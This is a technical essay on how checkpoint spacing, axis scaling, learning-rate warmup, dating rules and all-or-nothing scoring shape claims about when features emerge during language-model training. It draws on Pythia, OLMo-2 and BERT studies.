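Statisticians call a date interval-censored when they know only two times between which the event happened. If an annual checkup finds a condition that was absent a year earlier, the doctor knows it began in the past year but not in which month. Dates taken from checkpoints are also interval-censored, so a date of "step 1,000" in Pythia means that the event happened after step 512 and no later than step 1,000.

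Suppose feature A crossed its threshold in $(a_1, a_2]$ and feature B in $(b_1, b_2]$. A certainly came first only if $a_2 \le b_1$, so that A's interval ends before B's begins. The distance between the two crossings satisfies

$$b_1 - a_2 \;<\; t_B - t_A \;<\; b_2 - a_1.$$

When two features are measured at the same checkpoints, their intervals either coincide or don't overlap, so different dates establish the order, at least if the scores rise without noise. If the dates are equal, the order is unknown. The number of steps between the features is much less certain. In Pythia, a feature that crosses at step 990 is dated 1,000 and one that crosses at step 1,010 is dated 2,000, so a difference of 20 steps appears as 1,000. Features that cross at steps 520 and 990 are both dated 1,000, so a difference of 470 steps disappears.

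Reblitz-Richardson dates sentiment to step 2,000 and syntax to step 6,000 in OLMo-2. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so these dates correspond to a gap of between 3,000 and 5,000 steps, and the spacing didn't cause any error in the order. Dates from different studies are harder to compare because their intervals can partly overlap. Step 14,000 follows step 9,000 in the 32 Pythia checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used, while step 16,000 follows step 8,000 in the twenty-checkpoint sample that other studies use. A feature dated to step 14,000 in the first set could therefore have emerged before or after one dated to step 16,000 in the second.

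Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) give a real example of a tie in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. In their own BERT runs, attention heads began to link words to their syntactic neighbors before accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply. They looked for the same two changes in the five MultiBERTs runs with public checkpoints. Both changes appeared to happen within the first 20,000 steps, before the first saved checkpoint after initialization, so those runs are equally compatible with the order found in the BERT runs and with the reverse.

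### Doubling and fixed intervals

If each checkpoint is saved at twice the step of the last, an event dated to step $s$ falls in the interval $(s/2, s]$, so the uncertainty is a factor of two however late the event. If checkpoints are saved every $\Delta$ steps, the interval is $(s-\Delta, s]$, which has a fixed length but is a smaller fraction of $s$ for later events. The doubling schedule gives the narrower interval when $s < 2\Delta$. With a fixed spacing of 1,000 steps, the two intervals are equally wide at step 2,000.

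| True crossing | Interval, doubling grid | Interval, every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step 300 | 256–512 | 0–1,000 |
| Step 700 | 512–1,024 | 0–1,000 |
| Step 5,300 | 4,096–8,192 | 5,000–6,000 |
| Step 100,500 | 65,536–131,072 | 100,000–101,000 |

If a study keeps doubling the step number from one checkpoint to the next until the end of a Pythia run, its latest dates are uncertain by up to 65,536 steps, almost half of training. Studies that use only the checkpoints spaced every 1,000 steps can't determine the order of anything that emerges in the first 1,000.

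Pythia sensibly combines the two grids, but dates are still imprecise near the point where they meet. Checkpoints there fall at steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, so a date of 1,000 or 2,000 is uncertain by a factor of about two. By step 10,000, the uncertainty is about 11%.

### What a logarithmic axis does to a curve

Let $y(t)$ be a feature's score at step $t$. On a logarithmic axis, its slope is

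$$\frac{dy}{d\ln t} = t\,\frac{dy}{dt},$$

which is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number. Late changes look steeper than they do on an axis of steps, and early ones look flatter.

The simplest case is a feature that grows at a constant rate from step 0 to the end of training at step $S$, so that $y = t/S$. Half of its rise happens in the last doubling of the step count, from $S/2$ to $S$, a quarter in the doubling before that, and so on. Over Pythia's 143,000 steps, such a feature would be at 0.7% of its final strength at step 1,000 and 11% at step 16,000. On a log axis, it would seem to stay almost flat for the first 14 of the run's 17 doublings and then emerge late and suddenly, although it grew by the same amount at every step.

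Many learning curves rise quickly and then level off, as in

$$y = 1 - e^{-t/T}.$$

The constant $T$ sets how many steps the rise takes. The curve reaches 10% at $t = -T\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105\,T$ and 90% at $t = -T\ln 0.1 \approx 2.303\,T$. The ratio of these two steps is about 21.9, or $2^{4.45}$, whatever the value of $T$, so the rise takes about 4.45 doublings of the step count. A feature with $T = 100$ and one with $T = 10{,}000$ therefore have the same shape on a log axis, although the second takes a hundred times as many steps to emerge. On a linear axis, the first would look like a vertical line and the second like a slope.

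The steepest point of the curve also depends on the time axis. On a linear step axis, the slope is $e^{-t/T}/T$, which is greatest at step 0. On a log axis, the slope is $(t/T)\,e^{-t/T}$, which is greatest at $t = T$. A researcher who dates emergence by the fastest rise would therefore get step 0 from the linear plot and step $T$ from the log plot.

This curve also gives a rough standard for abruptness when each checkpoint comes at twice the step of the one before. Between steps $t$ and $2t$, the curve rises by $x - x^2$, where $x = e^{-t/T}$. This gain is never more than 0.25. If a score makes much more than a quarter of its total rise between two such checkpoints, it is changing faster than ordinary saturating growth from step 0. If it makes less than a quarter, a steep-looking plot is no reason to infer a sudden event.

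### When the axis can change an order

A training curve can be plotted against the logarithm of the step $t$, the number of tokens, or any other quantity $x = g(t)$ that keeps increasing during training. The slope on the new axis is $dy/dx = (dy/dt)/g'(t)$, so a suitable choice of $g$ can make almost any rising curve look gradual or abrupt. However, the order of two exactly known threshold crossings is the same on every such axis, because if A crosses its threshold at an earlier step than B, then $g(t_A) < g(t_B)$.

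Dates based on the steepest rise have no such protection. In this invented example, A follows the saturating curve with $T = 5{,}000$, and B follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that goes from 10% to 90% between about steps 1,560 and 2,440:

| Feature | Reaches 50% | Steepest on an axis of steps | Steepest on a log axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 3,466 | Step 0 | Step 5,000 |
| B | Step 2,000 | Step 2,000 | About step 2,040 |

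B reaches the 50% threshold before A on both axes. A's steepest rise comes before B's on an axis of steps but after it on a log axis, even though the model and checkpoints are the same.

Chen and colleagues dated their changes by acceleration. For a score $f$ and a chosen distance $\Delta$, they looked for the step with the sharpest upward bend:

$$\mathrm{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t\; \big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big].$$

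This rule also depends on the axis. A feature that grows at a constant rate follows a straight line when plotted against steps, but it bends upward everywhere on a log axis. Where no checkpoint was available at the distance the formula requires, the score was estimated from the available checkpoints so that the formula could still be evaluated. This estimate can't recover a bend that happened between two saved steps.

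Both features must also be dated on the same axis. Plotting each word against the number of times the model has seen it is a reasonable way to study learning efficiency, but it gives each word a separate time axis. A rare word that the model learns late in training could then come before a common word that it learns early.

### The changes near step 1,000 in Pythia

Several studies of Pythia report major changes near step 1,000. Ge and colleagues found that new latents begin to form around then and that most directions turn sharply. In *Learning to Read Out*, the readout changes most between steps 512 and about 1,600, and simple subject–verb agreement first appears in the outputs between steps 512 and 2,000. At about the same point, Pythia switches from saving checkpoints at doubling step counts to saving them every 1,000 steps. Its learning-rate warmup, in which the learning rate rises from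 zero to its peak, also ends around then, at step 1,430.

The schedule could produce such a cluster without any special event. Suppose a researcher looks for the largest change between neighboring checkpoints. The intervals get longer until they reach 1,000 steps and then stay that long, while saturating growth slows down throughout. The largest change therefore tends to fall in the first interval of full length. These are the shares of the total rise for two invented features whose timescales differ by a factor of ten:

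| Interval between checkpoints | $T$ = 2,000 | $T$ = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 256–512 | 10.6% | 1.3% |
| 512–1,000 | 16.8% | 2.3% |
| 1,000–2,000 | 23.9% | 4.6% |
| 2,000–3,000 | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| 3,000–4,000 | 8.8% | 4.2% |

Both seem to change most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. On Pythia's full grid, every such feature with $T$ above about 1,000 steps also seems to change most in that interval. Dividing each change by the length of its interval removes the effect.

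Uneven checkpoint spacing created a false peak in the small models that He and colleagues trained to study the readout's learning rate. They saved checkpoints at powers of two, at the end of training, and near step 2,479, where the first computing session ended. In three of the four runs, the dictionary's directions seemed to rotate most between that extra checkpoint and step 4,096. That interval was about 1,600 steps long, while the one before it was shorter than 450. He and colleagues attribute the peak to the long interval and don't base their timing on the peak.

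Their main result for Pythia is less likely to be an artifact of checkpoint spacing. They divided each change by the length of its interval on a log axis before adding the changes up over a window. The readout's ten strongest directions, whose movement they measured without a dictionary, moved most between steps 128 and 256 in the two smaller models and between steps 256 and 512 in the largest. Those intervals are shorter than the later ones, so interval length can't explain why the movement peaked there.

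The exact edges of the window He and colleagues found depend on which checkpoints were saved. Each candidate window covered a factor of about 3.2 in steps and had to start at a saved checkpoint, so it could start at step 512 or step 1,000 but not in between. When they resampled the latents of the Pythia-1B dictionary 400 times, the window from step 512 was selected in 283 samples and the one from step 1,000 in the other 117. These data allow little more precision than "between a few hundred and a few thousand steps."

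A third study puts a change slightly earlier. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, describe the hidden states of a document at each layer by two numbers:

$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} C^2}}, \qquad d_C = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr} C^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the vector from the average state of other documents to the average state of this document, and $C$ is the covariance of the states within the document. A high $u$ means the document is easy to tell apart from others, and $d_C$ is the effective number of directions in which its tokens vary. In eight fully trained models, the later layers all ended up in one region of the $(u, d_C)$ plane. In Pythia-1.4B, almost none of the later-layer states were in that region at step 256, but the vast majority were by step 512.

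Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition. The change clearly exceeds the quarter of the rise that saturating growth can make in one doubling. But Pythia has no checkpoint between those two steps, so the change could have taken anything from one step to 256. The share also measures how many states lie inside a boundary, so it would jump if all documents drifted steadily and reached the boundary at about the same time, even if no document's state jumped. This objection is somewhat weaker because a second quantity, which measures how far each layer's movement on the plane continues the previous layer's, fell from roughly 0.5 to near zero in the same interval.

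The spacing therefore explains why different events share the dates 512, 1,000 and 2,000, but it doesn't explain away the early changes themselves.

### The role of warmup

If warmup sets the timing, the change is a real event in the model rather than an artifact of measurement. But its date would then be specific to Pythia's training recipe, and a different warmup would move it.

A simple calculation shows how warmup can concentrate changes on a log axis. With a peak learning rate of $\eta$ and a warmup of $W$ steps, the sum of the learning rates up to step $t$ is about

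$$R(t) = \begin{cases} \eta\, t^2/(2W) & t \le W,\\[2pt] \eta\,(t - W/2) & t > W,\end{cases}$$

if we ignore the slow decay later on. This sum is a rough guide to how far the weights can have moved. During warmup, doubling the step count quadruples it. Well after warmup, doubling the step count only about doubles it. A feature that grows as $1 - e^{-R/k}$, for some constant $k$, would take 4.45 doublings to go from 10% to 90% if the learning rate were constant, but only about 2.2 if the whole rise fell within warmup. It could then make up to 47% of its rise in one doubling. So development before step 1,430 can look up to twice as abrupt on a log axis as the same development would later.

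He and colleagues tested the effect of warmup in their small models. One run used Pythia's warmup of 1,430 steps and another used 715, with everything else the same. The median readout feature peaked at step 64 in both runs, and the largest change in decoder norms came at step 1,024 in both. They conclude that halving the warmup did not change the timing on their checkpoint grid.

The grid was probably too coarse to detect the shift. The effect of the readout's learning rate suggests how large the shift should be. If the peak comes when $R$ reaches a fixed value during warmup, then the peak step $t$ is proportional to one over the square root of the learning rate. A fourfold increase should then halve the peak step, and each fourfold increase in the readout's learning rate did halve the median peak step. Halving the warmup doubles the learning rate at every step up to 715, so the same rule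 predicts a peak at about step 45 instead of 64. The nearest saved steps were 32 and 64, and 45 is midway between them on a log scale, so the measured peak could easily have stayed at 64.

Decoder-norm change does not identify the peak any more clearly. In the run with normal warmup, the changes leading up to steps 1,024 and 2,048 were almost equal, and the peak fell at step 2,048 in one of the three dictionary fits.

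Other results suggest that the shorter warmup did speed up learning. With it, the share of features that persisted throughout training fell from 40% to 1%, and the share that peaked early and decayed rose from 22% to 44%. Quadrupling the readout's learning rate moved these shares in the same direction, to 0.3% and 68%. Because the shares depend on the cutoffs between categories, He and colleagues put less weight on them. But the loss at step 1,024 was also 0.52 nats lower with the shorter warmup.

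A better test may already exist in a fifth run that He and colleagues trained with a warmup of 5,720 steps. They left it out because training stopped before the learning rate reached its peak, but that hardly matters for an event this early. A warmup four times as long should double the date of the median feature peak, from step 64 to step 128, which is one checkpoint later. The run's checkpoints are public, so fitting the same dictionary to them would show whether warmup sets the timing of this peak.

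Warmup can't explain every abrupt change. Chen and colleagues trained BERT models with a warmup of 10,000 steps, and the models' loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. But BERT differs from Pythia in its architecture and training objective, so this result is only weak evidence about when changes happen in Pythia.

### Whether OLMo-2 shows the same period

A similar change in another model family would suggest that the cluster occurs in language models more generally. In OLMo-2-7B, the readout changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1 to 3% of training. He and colleagues describe this as similar to Pythia's window, which spans 0.4 to 1.1% of training.

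The evidence for a shared period is weak. In the readout results, the OLMo-2 window did not stand out from the shuffled comparisons. It also comes about 18 times later in steps. Whether to compare the windows by step or by fraction of the run depends on what sets the pace of development. If development depends on the number of updates or on warmup, there is no reason to expect it at the same fraction of runs of very different lengths.

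The OLMo-2 window also begins exactly where the checkpoint spacing changes. For OLMo-2, He and colleagues used checkpoints every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 9,000, and the next one is at step 14,000. Their Pythia checkpoints change spacing at the same steps. When they resampled the latents of the Pythia-6.9B dictionary, the selected window began at step 512 in 222 of 400 samples, but in 134 it ran from step 9,000 to step 28,000, as in OLMo-2. Those steps are 6 to 20% of the way through Pythia's training, so the two windows match in step numbers and checkpoint spacing but not in fraction of training.

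This could be a coincidence, since the score corrects for interval length. Resampling the latents can't show whether it is, because the checkpoints stay fixed. A direct test would be to repeat the OLMo-2 analysis with the spacing change moved to, say, step 5,000 or 20,000. Until someone does that, the OLMo-2 window is poor evidence that Pythia's early changes happen at a typical point in training.

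### Plotting against the weights

Measuring time by changes in the model can reduce the dependence on steps. Chen and colleagues replotted their BERT results against the norm of the weights, which is the length of the vector of all the model's parameters, and report that the abrupt changes remained. If the score had jumped only when the weights were also growing unusually fast, the jump would have flattened on the new axis. They also found the abrupt changes when they used continuous scores instead of accuracy.

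Using the weight norm as the time axis preserves the order of threshold crossings only while the norm keeps increasing, and in some runs it may fall. The distance of the weights from their starting values can also fall, if the weights move back toward those values. Path length, the total distance the weights have traveled, can't decrease. But adding up the distances between saved checkpoints underestimates it whenever the weights didn't move in a straight line from one checkpoint to the next, and the error is likely to be larger over longer intervals.

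None of these axes narrows the interval in which a jump could have occurred, because the same two checkpoints bracket it on every axis. If an event falls between steps 256 and 512, plotting it against weight norm only places it between the norms at those two checkpoints.

### Regrouping the checkpoints

Regrouping checkpoints can show whether a result holds at coarser time resolution. Song and colleagues did this for one of their measurements, the rate at which the paths of different documents converge from layer to layer. A single checkpoint gave too little data near the point of interest, so they pooled the 19 Pythia-1.4B checkpoints into six groups. They then repeated the fit with groups that each spanned a factor of ten in training steps, and again with a factor of about 3.2. Under every grouping, the rate was about zero before the change and mostly positive afterward, with no jump.

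The check supports this gradual result, although groups that cover a factor of ten mix checkpoints from before and after step 512 and would blur a jump there. Song and colleagues regrouped only the convergence rate, so the check doesn't test the sudden rise in the share of states between steps 256 and 512. No regrouping of the released checkpoints could show how fast that rise was. Ge and colleagues' refit on every other checkpoint shows that the growth of new latents near step 1,000 doesn't depend on having all 32 checkpoints, but it also can't show what happened between steps 512 and 1,000.

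### A smoother save schedule

More precise dates need more checkpoints in the right places. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, criticized the inconsistent spacing of earlier studies and designed a schedule without sudden switches. They trained five GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters for a million steps each. The gap between checkpoints grew linearly with the step number, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end:

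$$\Delta(t) \approx 100 + 0.0249\,t.$$

Treating the checkpoint number $n$ as continuous, so that $dt/dn = \Delta(t)$, gives

$$n(t) \approx \frac{1}{0.0249}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{0.0249\,t}{100}\right).$$

At a million steps, this schedule gives about 222 checkpoints, the number Chang and colleagues report. For the first few thousand steps, it behaves like a fixed grid with a spacing of 100 to 200 steps. Later, each gap is about 2.5% of the current step, so the relative precision stays constant, as on a doubling grid, but is much finer than a factor of two.

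With these checkpoints, they could separate stages that wider spacing might merge. They compared the models' predictions with those of n-gram models, which predict a word from the frequencies of short word sequences. The language models were most similar to a model of single-word frequencies at around step 1,000. Their similarity to models of two-, three-, four- and five-word sequences then peaked in that order. A step in these runs covers about 33,000 tokens, compared with 2.1 million in Pythia, so these models had seen 64 times less text by step 1,000 than Pythia had by the same step.

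They also recorded the surprisal of a million tokens in context. Many of these curves rose or fell suddenly while the average loss fell smoothly, and the sudden changes often came at similar points in all five runs. A typical token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Coarse spacing is unlikely to explain sudden changes that appear on this grid and recur with different random seeds and data orders.

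The dates are less precise than the checkpoint schedule allows. Chang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each token's surprisal against the logarithm of the step, then dated the token to the step where the curve first fell halfway from chance to its minimum. The curve had about 25 linear segments. If these were evenly spaced on the log scale from step 100 to step 1,000,000, each would cover a factor of about 1.4 in steps, which is much wider than the gaps between late checkpoints. The smoothing makes noisy curves easier to date, but it could blur the order of two tokens that the model learned at nearly the same time.

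A schedule like this need not take more storage than Pythia's. By the same formula, a run of 143,000 steps would need about 145 checkpoints, compared with Pythia's 154. Around four would fall between steps 512 and 1,000, where Pythia has none, and about seven between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But it would have fewer checkpoints in the first 100 steps, where Pythia has eight including initialization, and wider gaps than Pythia after about step 36,000.

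## How the rule for "has emerged" can reverse an order

Even with a perfect instrument and a checkpoint at every step, a researcher would have only a curve of scores for each feature. Deciding from that curve when the feature emerged requires a rule, and two reasonable rules can put the same pair of features in opposite orders.

### Rules for dating

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as the accuracy of 0.70 that Reblitz-Richardson used for OLMo-2. It applies the same standard to every feature, but a feature whose score levels off just below the threshold never gets an emergence date. Liu and colleagues used 97% of each feature's own best score. A relative rule gives every feature a date, including those the model barely learns. If accuracy on a task never gets above 2%, the date is whichever checkpoint happened to come close to 2%.

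Other studies date emergence by the steepest rise in the score. This needs no threshold, but the date depends on the scale of the time axis, and the method assigns a date to any curve that rises, however slightly. For measures that rise and then fall, researchers can use the first peak or the step at which the area under the curve reaches half its total. A score that rises and levels off has no peak, and its half-area date depends on how long training continues. If the area is taken over the logarithm of the step, training four times as long roughly doubles the date, even if the score rose at the same step in both runs.

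### Two curves with two orders

Suppose linear probes for two binary features both start at chance, and their accuracies at step $t$ are

$$A(t) = 0.5 + 0.3\,(1 - e^{-t/300}), \qquad B(t) = 0.5 + 0.5\,(1 - e^{-t/600}).$$

A rises quickly but levels off at 0.8. B takes longer and approaches 1. These are their dates under several rules, first with a checkpoint at every step and then with the checkpoints that Pythia saved:

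| Rule | A | B | A in Pythia | B in Pythia | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 0.60 | 122 | 134 | 128 | 256 | A |
| Accuracy of 0.75 | 538 | 416 | 1,000 | 512 | B |
| Accuracy of 0.85 | Never | 722 | Never | 1,000 | B |
| Half of the feature's own rise | 208 | 416 | 256 | 512 | A |
| 90% of the final score | 397 | 966 | 512 | 1,000 | A |
| Steepest rise on a log axis | 300 | 600 | 256–512 | 512–1,000 | A |

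The curves cross at step 243, where both accuracies are two thirds. Any threshold between chance and two thirds puts A first, and any higher threshold puts B first. Both orders describe the curves correctly, since A starts to improve sooner and B becomes accurate sooner. With Pythia's checkpoints, a gap of 12 steps appears as 128, but the order stays the same under every rule in the table. Saving more checkpoints would therefore not settle which feature came first.

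If two curves never cross, every fixed threshold that both reach gives the same order. A relative rule, such as when a feature completes half of its own rise, can still reverse that order. For example, a third feature levels off at 0.6 with a timescale of 200 steps. Its accuracy is below B's at every step after the start, but it completes half of its rise at step 139, while B does so at step 416.

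The choice also matters in real data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tried fixed and relative thresholds on 91 tasks. With fixed thresholds, the order of the tasks was similar across models (average rank correlation of 0.81). With relative thresholds, this consistency disappeared.

One likely reason is that a relative rule also assigns dates to tasks the models never learn, and those dates are mostly noise. With a fixed threshold, the study tied all such tasks for last place. The correlation of 0.81 therefore depends on both whether models fail at the same tasks and whether they learn the others in the same order. Computing it only over tasks that both models learned would measure the agreement in order alone.

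### Concept Energy

The choice of rule for "has emerged" changes the main result of a study of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) asked whether the training loss becomes sensitive to a feature before a probe for that feature improves.

At each layer and checkpoint, they computed the gradient $g$ of the next-token loss with respect to the hidden state. This is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would raise the loss fastest. They also trained a linear probe for the feature and took the $k$ directions that its weights span, written as the columns of a matrix $U$. The share of the gradient's squared length that lies in those directions, over many token positions, is

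$$\pi = \frac{\sum \|U^\top g\|^2}{\sum \|g\|^2}.$$

In a hidden state with $d$ entries, $k$ random directions would capture $k/d$ of it on average. Wang and colleagues therefore define

$$\mathrm{OE} = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}, \qquad \mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{OE}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{OE}_{\text{control}}.$$

OE stands for Optimization Engagement and CE for Concept Energy. The control term comes from a probe trained on random labels for each word, as in selectivity. For example, the part-of-speech probe spans 15 directions in Pythia-410M, whose hidden states have 1,024 entries. Fifteen random directions would capture about 1.5% of the gradient, so if the probe's directions capture 3%, OE is about 1. If the control directions also capture 3%, CE is zero.

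The study covers 19 checkpoints, which roughly double in step number, and 12 tasks. Five are lexical statistics, such as how frequent a token is or how strongly two tokens are associated. Four are syntactic, and three are semantic: named entities and broad meaning categories for nouns and verbs. At each layer, Wang and colleagues dated decodability by the interval in which the probe's selectivity $M$ rose most per unit of log step, and used the interval's geometric midpoint as the date:

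$$\text{rise} = \frac{M(s') - M(s)}{\ln(s'/s)}, \qquad \text{date} = \sqrt{s\,s'}.$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the saved steps at the two ends of the interval. Wang and colleagues dated Concept Energy by its first clear peak. They then averaged the logarithms of the dates over layers, giving more weight to layers where Concept Energy reached higher values. Two events counted as simultaneous if their dates were within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, about half the distance between checkpoints.

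In Pythia-410M, the energy event came before the decodability event for 11 of the 12 tasks and coincided with it for part of speech. In Pythia-1B, energy came first for nine tasks, coincided for two dependency tasks and came slightly later for part of speech. Wang and colleagues conclude that changes in the loss geometry generally come at or before the probe's steepest improvement.

### Three dates for the energy event

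Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with two other rules for the energy event: the highest point of the curve, and the step at which half of the positive area under it had accumulated. The decodability dates stayed the same. Each cell gives the number of cases in which energy came earlier, at the same time, or later:

| Energy event | Tasks, 410M | Tasks, 1B | Layers, 410M | Layers, 1B |
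|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11/1/0 | 9/2/1 | 201/59/28 | 130/19/40 |
| Highest point | 8/2/2 | 7/3/2 | 129/78/81 | 87/25/77 |
| Half of cumulative area | 4/5/3 | 4/5/3 | 93/56/139 | 53/44/92 |

The choice of rule changes the order most for token frequency. In Pythia-410M, the energy event for token frequency came before the decodability event in 20 of 24 layers under the first-peak rule, but after it in 23 of 24 under the half-area rule.

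There is a reasonable argument for using the first peak. The hypothesis concerns the first time the loss concentrates on a feature, and a half-area date mostly reflects how long the concentration lasts. If energy peaks early and stays above zero for the rest of training, half the area will accumulate long after the peak. The early peaks may therefore be real despite the counts of 4/5/3, but the counts do show that "the loss geometry changes first" is too general, because it is true of the first peak and often false of the period in which most of the energy occurs. Wang and colleagues themselves say the order depends on how the energy event is defined.

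The first peak is also hard to identify reliably when there are several. About 45% of the layer curves in each model have more than one, and a bump can count as a peak if it rises a quarter of the curve's range above the valleys on both sides. The lexical tasks are most prone to this problem. Their probes have only one direction each, which makes random variation in OE nearly four times as large as for part of speech, and more than half of their curves have several peaks. Three of the study's four robustness checks provide little evidence about such curves because they used only part of speech, which has exactly one peak in every layer of both models.

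The layer counts have a further problem because the rule dates energy peaks to a checkpoint but decodability to the midpoint between two checkpoints. On a grid that doubles exactly, the two dates always differ by at least a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so under the peak rules no layer could count as a tie. Pythia's one shortened doubling, from step 512 to step 1,000, makes ties possible. If energy peaks at step 512 and the probe improves fastest over the next interval, the dates are 512 and 716, and the layer counts as a tie. If the same pattern occurs one checkpoint earlier, the dates are 256 and 362, and energy counts as earlier. Averaging over layers reduces this problem for the task counts.

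Under all three rules, energy came first in most layers of both models for verb meanings and for the association between neighboring tokens. Changing the rule also doesn't affect whether probes find syntax before semantics, because it shifts only the energy dates. The study compares two events for each feature and doesn't test the order in which the features emerge.

The authors acknowledge broader limitations. Concept Energy measures where the loss is sensitive, which isn't evidence that the model uses a feature, and its directions have the usual limits of linear probes. The main analysis covers two sizes of one model family, and most tasks have no matching behavioral test.

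### The date of agreement

Wang and colleagues compared all three kinds of date for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M. The decodability event came at step 297, the energy event at step 357, and the steepest rise in accuracy on BLiMP's agreement tests at step 1,414. The first two dates are averages over layers and count as simultaneous. The third is the geometric midpoint of the interval from step 1,000 to step 2,000.

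The gap between decodability and behavior doesn't depend on the definition of the energy event, and it is consistent with the delay that He and colleagues found between probes and outputs. It may still depend on what counts as decodable. The probe had to predict a verb's number from the words before it, in sentences where other nouns could lead to the wrong answer. A baseline given only the last of those words was right 84.7% of the time, and the probe reached 93% after roughly 1,000 steps. If emergence required beating the baseline, decodability could emerge considerably later than step 297, closer to when the behavior emerged. The probe and BLiMP also used different sentences, so some of the remaining gap could come from differences in difficulty between the tests.

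In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues dated behavior by the checkpoint at which the model's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies, or to the statistics of two- or three-token sequences. Energy peaked before that checkpoint in all six combinations of model and sequence length. But models first approach these simple statistics and then move away as they learn to use more context. The closest checkpoint marks the end of the approach, while a steepest-rise rule would pick an earlier checkpoint during it.

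### All-or-nothing scores

A researcher has to choose a score before applying any dating rule. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed how much this choice can matter. They studied abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger, but the same arithmetic applies to training time.

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent. If the answer has $L$ tokens and the score requires all of them to be right, the expected accuracy is

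$$\text{accuracy} = p^L.$$

For a five-token answer, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises whole-answer accuracy from 3% to 33%, and raising it to 0.95 raises accuracy to 77%. Steady progress on individual tokens therefore looks like a long flat period followed by a sharp rise when measured by whole-answer accuracy. The average number of wrong tokens, $L(1-p)$, falls steadily over the same range.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact accuracy on long answers rose sharply with model size, while an edit distance computed from the same outputs improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on the large BIG-Bench test collection appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit when the correct option is the most probable and none otherwise. For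 the LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

A small test set adds to the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 3% scores zero on a 20-question test more than half the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems, all the GPT-3 models scored above chance.

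All-or-nothing scores can also reverse an order, because they penalize long answers. In this invented example, the per-token probability for feature D is $1-e^{-t/1000}$ and its answers have five tokens. Feature E has one-token answers and improves half as fast:

| Feature | Tokens per answer | Token probability reaches 50% | Exact accuracy reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | Step 693 | Step 2,045 |
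| E | 1 | Step 1,386 | Step 1,386 |

A similar effect applies to tasks with several steps. All the tasks in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* are scored by exact match, and some chain simpler tasks together, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". If a model gets each of two steps right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the whole chain right 64% of the time. The chain then can't reach a fixed threshold before either of its parts. The study reports that composite tasks usually emerge after their components, but some of this delay would occur even if models had nothing extra to learn about combining the steps.

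The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes how much of emergence the choice of score explains. It objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French, still show jumps under other scores. It also criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the range of scores by their typical change from one model to the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, which is below the cutoff for emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

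The reply closest to checkpoint studies is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which examined intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create that turning point. But loss usually falls more and more slowly, so a small range of loss late in training can cover many steps, and a turn that is sharp when plotted against loss could be gradual when plotted against steps.

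*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs with different random seeds. Models trained to add numbers fell into groups of good and bad performers on problems of unfamiliar length, even when scored by a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at the same point. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves wrote that their results don't rule out genuine emergent abilities. A sensible minimum for checkpoint studies is to report a continuous score alongside the all-or-nothing one and compare features whose answers have the same length.

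### Averages that hide abrupt changes

Smooth curves can also be artifacts of averaging over test examples. Suppose a model learns each example in a single step, and the share of examples it has learned by step $t$ is $1 - e^{-t/1000}$. The average score then rises smoothly along that curve.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt changes that the average loss conceals. They first followed the loss on each example separately. Since one example can depend on several skills learned at different times, they also split each example's loss into contributions from different directions in the space of the model's weights. If the weights change by $\Delta\theta$ between neighboring checkpoints, the loss on an example $x$ changes by approximately

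$$\Delta L_x \approx \sum_b (g_x \cdot b)\,(\Delta\theta \cdot b),$$

where $g_x$ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the weights, and each $b$ is a direction in which the loss curves strongly. Their method, called POLCA, adds a correction for that curvature. It then adds up the contributions over training and groups examples whose curves along the same direction look alike.

They tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, recording the loss every 20 steps. One skill was carrying a 1 from the previous digit. Grouping the output tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position but not by carrying. In the best group, 51.4% of tokens involved a carry, compared with 97.3% in the best POLCA group. After the average loss leveled off, around step 1,000, abrupt changes began in 35.5% of the POLCA groups and in none of the ordinary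 groups.

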